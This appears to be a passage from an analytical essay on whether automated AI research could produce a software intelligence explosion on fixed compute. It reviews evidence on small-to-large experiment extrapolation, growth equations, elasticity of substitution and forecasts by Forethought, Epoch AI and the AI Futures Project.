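The most direct test is to train small and large models and check whether the small-model results predict which large models perform best. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for the choice of training text in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

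Experiments on models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection of training data in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Each small model took about 2% of the large model's compute. Many of the mistakes were probably between collections of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Chance also contributed, since scores for the same collection could vary by a couple of percentage points between repeated runs of the largest model.

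Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating trends from models trained at several sizes. For a given amount of compute, none was more accurate than ranking models at one size. The trends often appeared to cross, which a ranking at a single size cannot predict, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

The choices improved steadily as the small models used more compute. The study had only one target, the 1-billion-parameter model, so this result does not favour the frontier-relative measure. It shows that larger test models predict that target better, but not whether a 10-billion-parameter target would need larger test models. The released models could provide a rough answer over a smaller range if someone treated one of the middle sizes as the target and checked whether the size needed for 80% accuracy fell in proportion.

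Rankings can reverse over a much smaller increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to reuse a limited supply of training text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better in one with 80 million. If the best number of repetitions falls steadily as models grow, researchers may be able to predict such reversals from the trend across small models, even though no single small model would give them the right number for a larger one.

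### Optimisers that lose their advantage

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many papers claim that a new optimiser is up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one carefully. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

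From this trend, they predict that Muon, one of the best optimisers for the smaller models, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. They did not train a model of that size to check. Kimi K2, a far larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon, so its developers presumably expected it to help.

A laboratory that tested Muon only at 0.1 billion parameters would have overestimated its value. But Muon's advantage had already visibly declined by 1.2 billion parameters, and training a model of that size takes a tiny fraction of a frontier run's compute. Researchers can use a series of small runs to see that an advantage is disappearing.

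Wen and colleagues also found that much of the reported advantage came from poor comparisons. Adjusting one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe made AdamW twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. This casts doubt on some reports of ideas that worked in small models but failed in large ones. If the original comparison was unfair, the idea may never have worked at any size, and a more careful small experiment would have shown that.

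### Predicting the rest of a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Laboratories use it in post-training, but until recently they could not reliably predict what more compute would achieve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a method for doing this. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate early in training and extrapolated it.

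For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance at 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Both curves extrapolated by a factor of two or three within a single run. These results show that the early part of a run can predict the rest, but they don't show that a small model can predict a large one.

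The comparisons between methods were less reassuring, because some methods that looked better at first ended up worse, although Khatri and colleagues could often identify these early from the fitted curves. They also tested calculating part of the model's output more precisely. This made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of their recipe was in place, but it helped the larger mixture-of-experts model, so someone who tested only the smaller model would have seen little reason to include it.

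### The cost of checking at larger sizes

Small models alone can't show whether their results will hold in larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about every kind of small-scale substitute and concludes that researchers have to check with larger experiments. They can use less compute by screening many ideas in small runs and testing only the most promising ones in larger runs.

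In this invented example, a laboratory's largest run grows 100-fold, from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Its screening runs stay the same size, its ranking runs grow tenfold, and its confirming runs grow 100-fold because they are always 1% of the largest run.

| Stage | Number of runs | Total compute at first (FLOP) | Total compute later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
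| Ranking | 50 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Confirming | 5 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| All stages | 1,055 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^26 |

The same research programme now takes 50 times as much compute, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.85. The five confirming runs' share of that compute rises from 45% to 91%. So even if small runs answer most questions, a few essential checks that must grow with the frontier can make frontier-relative compute close to the right measure for a laboratory.

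A laboratory can use less compute by testing several improvements in the same large run. The final training run also tests everything in it, but a failure at that stage is very expensive. Improvements interact, which makes a combined test harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the changes they studied together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. If a combined run does worse than expected, researchers need more runs to find the cause.

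### How automated researchers could learn more from small runs

Laboratories have long tried to get more information from small runs. Methods developed since 2021 set up models so that the best training settings for a small model are close to the best for a large one. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Both techniques help developers scale up a recipe they have already chosen. It is harder to predict whether a new idea will improve the recipe.

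*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers underrate small models because they don't tune them enough. Tuning means adjusting hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. In models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the hyperparameter combinations tested came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million.

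A researcher who tries only a few combinations may therefore get a poor result from a small model and wrongly blame the idea. Lourie and colleagues looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations at each size they saw no pattern, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate the law reliably. With 64 the pattern was clear, and with 256 the law accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters.

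Trying hundreds of combinations is tedious for people but would suit AI agents. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs take less than 256 GPU-hours. The researchers also used their method to find the best place in a transformer for its normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. They reached the answer that the field had taken years to settle on, although they already knew it. They warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate further, and that research on training data probably needs other techniques.

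*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes one such technique, based on more than 20,000 training runs. When small models used standard learning rates, the correlation between their ranking of data recipes and that of larger models was below 0.75. Training small models of the same size with very low learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

Better scoring can also help. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models were more informative on some tests when scored by the probability they gave to correct answers rather than by how many answers they got right. For several benchmarks, including two coding tests, this method identified the better training data in more than 80% of comparisons, using 0.01% of the large model's compute. It brought no such improvement on two mathematics benchmarks.

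Researchers can also save compute by stopping unpromising runs early, but whether the early results are reliable depends on what they are comparing. Magnusson and colleagues compared training datasets and found that an unfinished run was as informative as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute. But when Wen and colleagues compared optimisers, they found that the ranking could change several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Automated researchers would need to learn which comparisons they can stop early.

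All these methods raise x, the gain from extrapolation, but a single improvement only postpones the problem if the largest runs keep growing. Learning the same amount from a hundredth of the compute would offset about three years of growth by a factor of 4.4 to 5 a year. To keep up with the frontier for longer, researchers would have to keep finding better ways to experiment.

### Research that depends less on the size of the largest run

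Architectures and optimisers are hard to test with little compute because researchers usually have to train a new model from scratch. Post-training experiments take less compute to repeat because many can start from the same trained model, as with Olmo 3. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute used for its initial training.

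But post-training research needs to start from a capable model. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training and learning from human feedback would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, even though researchers could have thought of both ideas. These experiments also get more expensive as the starting model grows, which may be partly why OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5.

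Work on training data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI says better practice tasks for reinforcement learning could drive rapid progress without larger training runs. Fixing errors in these tasks might help models of many sizes, and researchers can find some of the errors by reading the tasks. Other data choices, such as how often to repeat the same text, clearly depend on model size.

Engineers can test faster code for running models without training a model or using much compute. They can run the new code on one layer of a large model, check that the output is the same, and time it. The compute needed for the test depends on the size of the layer and hardly at all on how long the model took to train, so total compute is a good measure for this work. Faster code gives a laboratory more usable FLOP from the same chips, but it doesn't raise algorithmic efficiency, A. Automated researchers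 with few chips could still work productively on faster code until they ran out of easy improvements.

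## What does each measure imply for a software intelligence explosion?

Under the total measure, better algorithms can give a laboratory more experiments as well as more automated researchers, so fixed hardware does not have to stop progress from accelerating. Under the frontier-relative measure, better algorithms provide only more researchers, so an explosion depends on how well their work can substitute for near-frontier experiments.

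With σ near zero, a software intelligence explosion is less likely under the frontier-relative measure than under the total one, as people usually assume. But if researchers can replace near-frontier experiments reasonably well, an explosion is more likely under the frontier-relative measure, because it implies that past progress took less research input, which makes research look more productive.

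### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with the growth equation from the first section:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and F is research effort. If φ is 1, constant research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as the easy improvements run out, and if φ is above 1, it grows.

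If λ is 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Unless φ is above 1, progress can accelerate on fixed hardware only if better algorithms lead to more research effort. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does and takes c units of compute to run. If a laboratory has H human researchers and devotes inference compute K_inf to such systems, its labour is

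L = H + A · K_inf / c

Once automated researchers far outnumber human ones, labour grows in proportion to A. The effect on progress depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and so to A. Progress, dA/dt, is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and there is an explosion if φ + λ is above 1.
- If σ is 1, research effort grows as A^(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute. There is an explosion if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1.
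- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the fixed compute. Only A^φ keeps growing, so there is an explosion only if φ is above 1.

The threshold is 1 in each case because, if dA/dt is proportional to A^n, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−n) times as long as the one before. When n is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long, and when n is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer. The table applies this to an invented example where φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8, and compute and labour have equal weights.

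| σ | Exponent on A | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer |
| Below 1 | 0.3 | 62% longer |

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. They conclude that an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

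When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. A laboratory with substitutable inputs therefore needs returns above 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ is 1, it needs returns above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal.

These conditions show whether progress accelerates, but the equation becomes unrealistic if it accelerates for long. Ho and Whitfill point out that the underlying growth model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

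### How fast research could go on fixed compute

The difference between substitutes and complements matters well before the long run. In the first section's table, a thousandfold increase in labour raised research effort 266-fold at a σ of 2 and about twofold at 0.5. The same increase in labour would raise research effort about 330-fold at a σ of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate for the total measure, and not at all at a σ of zero, which is how they read the frontier-relative estimate.

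The speed of progress is proportional to research effort only if λ is 1. With a λ of 0.5, progress would be about 16 times faster at a σ of 2 and 1.4 times faster at a σ of 0.5.

In a Forethought note, Davidson calculates the maximum speed of research if labour were unlimited and compute stayed fixed. Assuming equal weights for labour and compute, he finds a ceiling of about 6 times the current speed at a ρ of −0.4, the value borrowed from manufacturing, and 32 times at −0.2. The table also shows the speed with a thousand times as much labour, and the ceiling if compute has two thirds of the weight.

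| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. He argues that with unlimited labour, a laboratory could optimise every part of its software, come up with much better ideas, design each experiment more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory could gain far less from comparable changes, so estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck in AI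 research.

Davidson also argues that the standard estimates cover too short a period. Studies that follow producers for longer tend to find higher values of ρ, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that producers need time to find methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

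Another difference is that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. A laboratory also doesn't need progress in every line of research, so it can concentrate on those that need the least compute, such as better training data or better tools for existing models.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. That would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected, since he sees little difference between the two values until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the difference matters sooner, because with a thousand times as much labour, research is a third as fast at −0.2 as at 0.

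Davidson's range also depends on equal weights for labour and compute. At the current mix of inputs, the weight on compute equals its share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. With a ρ of −0.2, unlimited labour could then speed up research at most 7.6-fold, which is lower than Davidson finds plausible. To raise that limit to thirtyfold, ρ would have to be about −0.12. So anyone confident that unlimited labour would speed up research at least thirtyfold should think labour and compute are closer to Cobb–Douglas than Davidson's range suggests.

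Some of his reasons are weaker under the frontier-relative measure. Reorganising a laboratory doesn't shrink its largest training run, and better experimental design has to keep up as the largest runs become more capable.

### Better algorithms can make experiments cheaper

In their conditions for a software intelligence explosion, Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms increase the number of automated researchers but not the number of experiments. If, as Davidson argues, the same chips could also run more experiments, the conditions change.

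Research effort is then F(A · K, A · K_inf/c), leaving out the few human researchers. In a CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the output, so A comes out as a common factor:

F(A · K, A · K_inf/c) = A · F(K, K_inf/c)

Compute is fixed, so research effort grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is now φ + λ > 1 for both substitutes and complements. For example, if a laboratory has 1,000 automated researchers and runs 100 experiments at a time, ten researchers work on each. If efficiency doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and runs 200 experiments, so no researcher has to wait for chips even if each experiment needs exactly ten researchers.

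The economists accepted the point for the total measure. Under the frontier-relative measure, however, algorithmic efficiency cancels:

E = x · (A · K)/(A · T) = x · K/T

As the best model becomes more capable, keeping experiments near the frontier uses up all the compute saved. If researchers and near-frontier experiments are complements, an explosion still requires φ above 1.

Many useful experiments probably fall between these cases. The scale exponent, δ, can be extended to cover algorithmic efficiency, although Whitfill and Wu don't do this:

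E = x · A · K/(A · T)^δ

With K and T fixed, the number of useful experiments grows as A^(1−δ). The number of researchers grows faster, in proportion to A, so if the inputs are complements, experiments are the bottleneck. An explosion then requires φ + (1 − δ)λ > 1, which is equivalent to returns to research above 1/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.5, the returns must be above 2. In the earlier example of a laboratory that screens ideas in small runs and confirms a few in large ones, δ was about 0.85, so the returns must be above 6.7. Reducing the compute that experiments need therefore removes the bottleneck only if most of the compute goes to experiments that don't have to scale with the frontier.

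### Researchers and experiments may improve at different rates

The economists also pointed out that this argument assumes the same improvements make both AI researchers and experiments cheaper. Most experiments involve training models, while using an AI researcher means running a model that has already been trained. A laboratory could halve the cost of running its models, for instance by storing their parameters with fewer digits, without making training any cheaper.

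The discussion therefore moved on to a version with two kinds of efficiency, A_cog for cognitive labour and A_exp for experiments:

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

If the inputs are complements, the slower kind of progress limits both. An explosion in cognitive labour then requires both φ_cog + λ and φ_exp + λ to be above 1. The only exception is a φ_cog above 1, which would allow an explosion with human researchers alone. If the inputs are substitutes, only one of the sums needs to be above 1, because the faster-growing input can make up for the slower one.

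Suppose λ is 0.7, φ_cog is 0.5 and φ_exp is 0.1. Then λ + φ_cog is 1.2 for cognitive labour, and λ + φ_exp is 0.8 for experiments. An explosion occurs if the two inputs are substitutes, but if they are complements, progress slows even though AI researchers keep getting cheaper.

Algorithmic efficiency may indeed improve more slowly for small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it has risen about 1.5-fold a year in small-scale pretraining and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the compute needed to run an AI researcher fell at the frontier rate, and the compute needed for a small experiment fell at the small-scale rate, then after five years a laboratory with fixed hardware could run about 98 times as many researchers but only 7.6 times as many small experiments. If researchers and experiments were strict complements, research effort would rise 7.6-fold, which is still a large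 increase without new hardware.

The gap could narrow because laboratories increasingly use experiment compute to generate data and let models practise tasks, both of which involve running models as well as training them. Improvements that let AI researchers run on less compute would also reduce the compute needed for this work.

### Freezing the frontier

A laboratory can run more near-frontier experiments if it stops making its best model more capable. The economists suggested this as a possible way to keep algorithmic efficiency from cancelling out. The laboratory would use better algorithms to train an equally capable model with less compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The number of near-frontier experiments it could run would then grow in proportion to A.

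If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the largest run needs a tenth of the compute, and so does each experiment at 1% of that run's size. The same budget then covers ten times as many experiments. The compute saved on the largest run adds comparatively little. In 2024, moving everything OpenAI spent on final training runs to experiments would have increased its experiment budget by only 11%.

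The main drawback of freezing the frontier is that the automated researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous but not more capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that any model in which AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It treats such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. A laboratory that freezes its frontier gives up that option during the freeze.

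How much this costs depends on what the AI systems can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of AI labour that a unit of compute supplies. If people have to do the remaining tasks, they become the bottleneck. In this model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

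times what the human researchers could produce alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and not how easily labour can replace compute. The paper uses a value of 0.61. The limit is then about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%.

A freeze at the halfway point would therefore bring only modest gains. Once AI can do every task, as Whitfill and Wu assume, this limit disappears, and a laboratory could gain much more from a freeze.

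The laboratory could later use its larger workforce to develop a more capable model, or apply its improved algorithms at full scale. If efficiency had risen 1,000-fold, returning the largest run to its original compute would give the new model effectively 1,000 times as much training as the frozen one. But the number of near-frontier experiments would fall back to its original level, and the researchers would have tested their new methods only on much less capable models. If small experiments are a poor guide to large models, many of those methods might fail.

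The freeze might also stop producing savings. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only models that use enough compute to benefit from them:

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so C is 1,000. As A rises to 20, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with a T of 50. When A reaches about 32, it needs a T of about 32, and further increases in A don't reduce this, because a model of that size cannot make use of them. A frozen frontier would make the largest run about three times cheaper and then no cheaper. The real dependence on scale is probably much weaker, but any dependence of this kind would reduce what a laboratory gains from shrinking its models.

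### Slower growth in past research means higher returns

The choice of measure also affects estimates of the returns to research. If software progress is steady, the growth rate of A stays constant over time. In the growth equation, this requires

(1 − φ) · g_A = λ · g_F

where g_A and g_F are the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Rearranging gives

λ/(1 − φ) = g_A/g_F

If research effort grew more slowly, a given amount of software progress implies higher returns to that effort. Research effort probably grew more slowly under the frontier-relative measure, because much of the growth in experiment compute went into making each experiment larger.

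To show the size of the effect, Ho and Whitfill use logarithmic growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022. The annual rates are about 1.3 for compute (about 3.7-fold growth), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for software efficiency (threefold). They base compute's two-thirds share on OpenAI's 2024 spending. The simplest calculation gives 59%, and several adjustments raise that to about 75%.

With a Cobb–Douglas function, growth in research effort is the average growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares. The total measure gives

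g_F = (2/3) · 1.3 + (1/3) · 0.85 = 1.15

so the returns are 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. On fixed compute, only labour grows, so the test for an explosion is whether the returns multiplied by labour's share are above 1. The result is 0.32, far below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill reach the same conclusion by reducing their estimates of the returns to a third.

They did not repeat the calculation for the frontier-relative measure, but the arithmetic is simple if the number of near-frontier experiments has been constant. Only labour then contributed to growth in research effort:

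g_F = (1/3) · 0.85 = 0.28

The returns are now 3.9, and multiplying them by labour's share gives 1.29, which is above the threshold. Labour's share cancels out of this calculation, because the result is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. If a growing workforce has produced even faster software growth without extra experiments, a workforce that grows as fast as the software can make progress accelerate.

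The table repeats this calculation for other values of σ. Each figure is the returns to research multiplied by the percentage by which research effort eventually rises when A rises by 1%. A figure above 1 means an explosion if φ is below 1.

| Measure | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, experiments get no cheaper | 0 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Total, experiments get cheaper as A rises | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
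| Frontier-relative, constant number of experiments | 0 | 1.29 | 3.9 |

In the middle row, better algorithms also reduced the compute that past experiments needed. The number of experiments of a given capability therefore grew at a rate of 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4, which lowers the returns to 0.58. So the argument that an explosion is still possible when the inputs are complements also makes past research look less productive. On these figures, software would have had to improve more than 30-fold a year for the returns to exceed 1.

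Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ correspond to the right-hand column for the total measure and the left-hand column for the frontier-relative one. Neither case gives an explosion on these figures, but 0.96 is much too close to 1 to rule out an explosion. An explosion looks most likely if near-frontier experiments are the right input and researchers can substitute for them fairly easily, but Whitfill and Wu's data do not support that combination.

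### High returns can delay a bottleneck

Even if σ is below 1, high returns affect how long a burst of rapid progress lasts. Suppose labour suddenly becomes unlimited, which raises research effort to its ceiling. Progress speeds up at once and then slows as improvements become harder to find. It is back at its original pace when efficiency has risen by a factor of

(ceiling on research effort)^(returns to research)

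With a ρ of −0.4 and two thirds of the weight on compute, the ceiling is about 2.8. If returns are 0.96, as the total measure gives when experiments don't come to need less compute, progress would return to its original pace after a gain of only about 2.6-fold. With the frontier-relative measure's returns of 3.9, that would happen after a gain of about 51-fold, so the same σ is consistent with either a brief or a long acceleration.

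If σ is exactly zero, the two measures differ even more. Under the frontier-relative measure, steady progress with a constant number of near-frontier experiments requires φ to be 1, which is unusually high. Software would then keep improving at its usual rate on fixed hardware, without an explosion.

Under the total measure, again assuming experiments don't come to need less compute, the same strict bottleneck would mean that past progress depended on rapid growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow quickly. With a λ of 1, the pace of progress would halve by the time efficiency had risen about 1.8-fold.

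The Cobb–Douglas result for the frontier-relative measure is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. It would fall below the threshold of 1 if the number of near-frontier experiments grew by more than about 13% a year, or if software efficiency only doubled each year. It would be exactly 1 if staff tripled each year, and about 4 if the number of near-frontier experiments fell by a quarter each year.

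The figure for compute growth is uncertain too, because Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending on compute. Chips have become cheaper, so the amount of compute probably grew faster than spending. Faster compute growth would put the total measure's result below 0.32.

Including academic staff and compute in research input would instead raise the estimated returns under either measure. OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere, and Ho and Whitfill expect that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of leading companies, so counting them would lower the growth of research input.

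## Which measure do current forecasts use?

Most current forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use the total measure, often without mentioning the alternative. Forethought's main forecast is a compromise between the two measures, and Epoch AI leans towards the frontier-relative one in its latest discussion. None of them assumes the near-zero σ that Whitfill and Wu found under the frontier-relative measure.

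Changing only the measure would make an explosion more likely in most of these models, because it raises the estimated returns to research, but also setting σ near zero would make an explosion much less likely.

### Forethought's forecasts

Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Their estimate from data on image recognition was about 1.4, and estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements not included in these figures, they guessed the returns for AI were between 1 and 4.

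That calculation includes neither experiment compute nor σ. Eth and Davidson instead lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers would no longer have a growing supply of hardware. They favour the lower end if progress needs large experiments, and the higher end if much of it can come from better prompts and software that helps a model use tools. They call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" but don't give a probability.

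This leaves the choice of measure implicit. Under the total measure, the original range of 1 to 4 must be lowered somewhat, because growing compute contributed to progress that the calculation attributes to researchers. If near-frontier experiments are the right input and their number stayed constant, researchers were the only input that grew, so there is less reason to lower the range. Even then, high returns would not produce an explosion if σ were near zero.

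Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this analysis into a numerical forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They combine labour and experiment compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, which has a σ of 1, and weight the two equally. They hold experiment compute constant, and better algorithms supply more labour but no extra experiments.

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They put the returns to research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assume that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits.

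They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure a year of progress at the recent rate. Because they attribute half of that progress to growing compute, three years of progress on fixed hardware requires six years' worth of software improvements.

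The choice of measure affects the forecast through the estimated returns to research. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition and raise it to 4 to include gains in capability and better post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute would stop growing. This reduction is small partly because they think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training the best models, and growth in compute has not allowed more experiments of that size. They still make some reduction because that growth did allow more experiments the size of GPT-3. Two further adjustments, for the fixed scale of hardware and for improvements becoming harder to find, bring the median down to 1.2.

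For a rough estimate of how much the step from 4 to 3 matters, suppose compute and staff grew at the rates Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, 1.3 and 0.85 a year in logarithmic terms. If the two are weighted equally, staff would account for about 40% of the growth in research effort under the total measure, so the returns would fall from 4 to 1.6. Under the frontier-relative measure, with a constant number of experiments, the returns would stay at 4. The table applies the two later adjustments in proportion and keeps Forethought's range of a factor of three on either side of the median.

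| Past experiments | Returns after this step | Final median | Chance that returns exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total measure | 1.6 | 0.6 | 28% |
| Published compromise | 3 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Frontier-relative, constant number | 4 | 1.6 | 71% |

The growth rates come from one company since late 2022, while the 1.4 comes from a decade of computer vision research, so these figures indicate only the direction and rough size of the change. Still, the choice of measure alone could change the model's forecast from probable acceleration to probable slowdown.

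All three rows keep σ at 1, which Forethought acknowledges is an important assumption. With equal weights and the σ of about 0.7 taken from manufacturing, even unlimited labour could make research only about 6 times faster, which is less than the median initial speed-up of 8. With σ near zero, there would be almost no speed-up.

Davidson and Houlden support the higher figure with researchers' estimates. In one set of interviews, researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With a few other assumptions, this implies that the automated researchers would speed up software progress about 21-fold. But the largest training run is the same under both budgets, so total and frontier-relative compute fall by the same factor, and the answers fit either measure.

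### Models in which ideas make compute go further

Some models avoid estimating σ by multiplying the inputs together, in the style of the economist Charles Jones. One version for research on constant compute can be written as

dA/dt = A^φ · (A^a · K)^κ · (A^b · L)^λ

Here a is how much algorithmic improvements increase effective experiment compute, and b is how much they increase the effectiveness of AI researchers. The exponents κ and λ are how much progress depends on each input. The model multiplies the inputs, so it is a Cobb–Douglas model with σ = 1. It uses the total measure, and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve.

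If physical compute and the number of researchers are fixed, progress accelerates when φ + aκ + bλ is above 1. The forecast therefore depends on these few parameters, but the model gives no probability that progress will accelerate. The parameter b is the hardest to estimate because discoveries in other fields do not in themselves make the researchers there more effective.

People who favour this form argue that a CES function describes research at a single moment, whereas an explosion depends on what happens as ideas accumulate. Even if extra labour hardly speeds up research today, better algorithms could later make the same compute more productive. This argument holds under the total measure if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but it fails under the frontier-relative measure, where the efficiency gain cancels and the term aκ disappears.

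If φ is −0.2, κ is 0.4, λ is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 1.8, for example, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Removing aκ lowers the sum to 0.7, which makes progress slow down. Re-estimating φ from past data would reverse part of this change, because slower past growth in experiments implies a higher φ.

### The AI Futures Project's model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier AI 2027 model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before full automation.

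The model gives fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. It combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function and treats them as mild complements, with a median ρ of −0.155 (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.87). Experiment compute enters as an absolute amount raised to the power 0.65, so a tenfold increase in compute raises this input about 4.5 times. This is a version of the total measure because the size of the largest training run does not appear.

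However, the exponent of 0.65 has the same effect as assuming that the compute needed per experiment grows partly with frontier training compute. If experiment compute K and training compute T stay in fixed proportion, the number of useful experiments, K/T^δ, grows as K^(1−δ), so an exponent of 0.65 corresponds to a δ of 0.35.

The model then multiplies the result by research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that the model can forecast progress after coding is automated because superhuman taste then speeds up research further. Taste is outside the CES function, so a shortage of experiment compute does not cap the benefits of better taste.

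Better taste can cause an explosion by itself if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the probability of this is 38%, and the median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is five years. Lifland's own overall estimate is two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is one and a half, because both expect faster progress than the model predicts.

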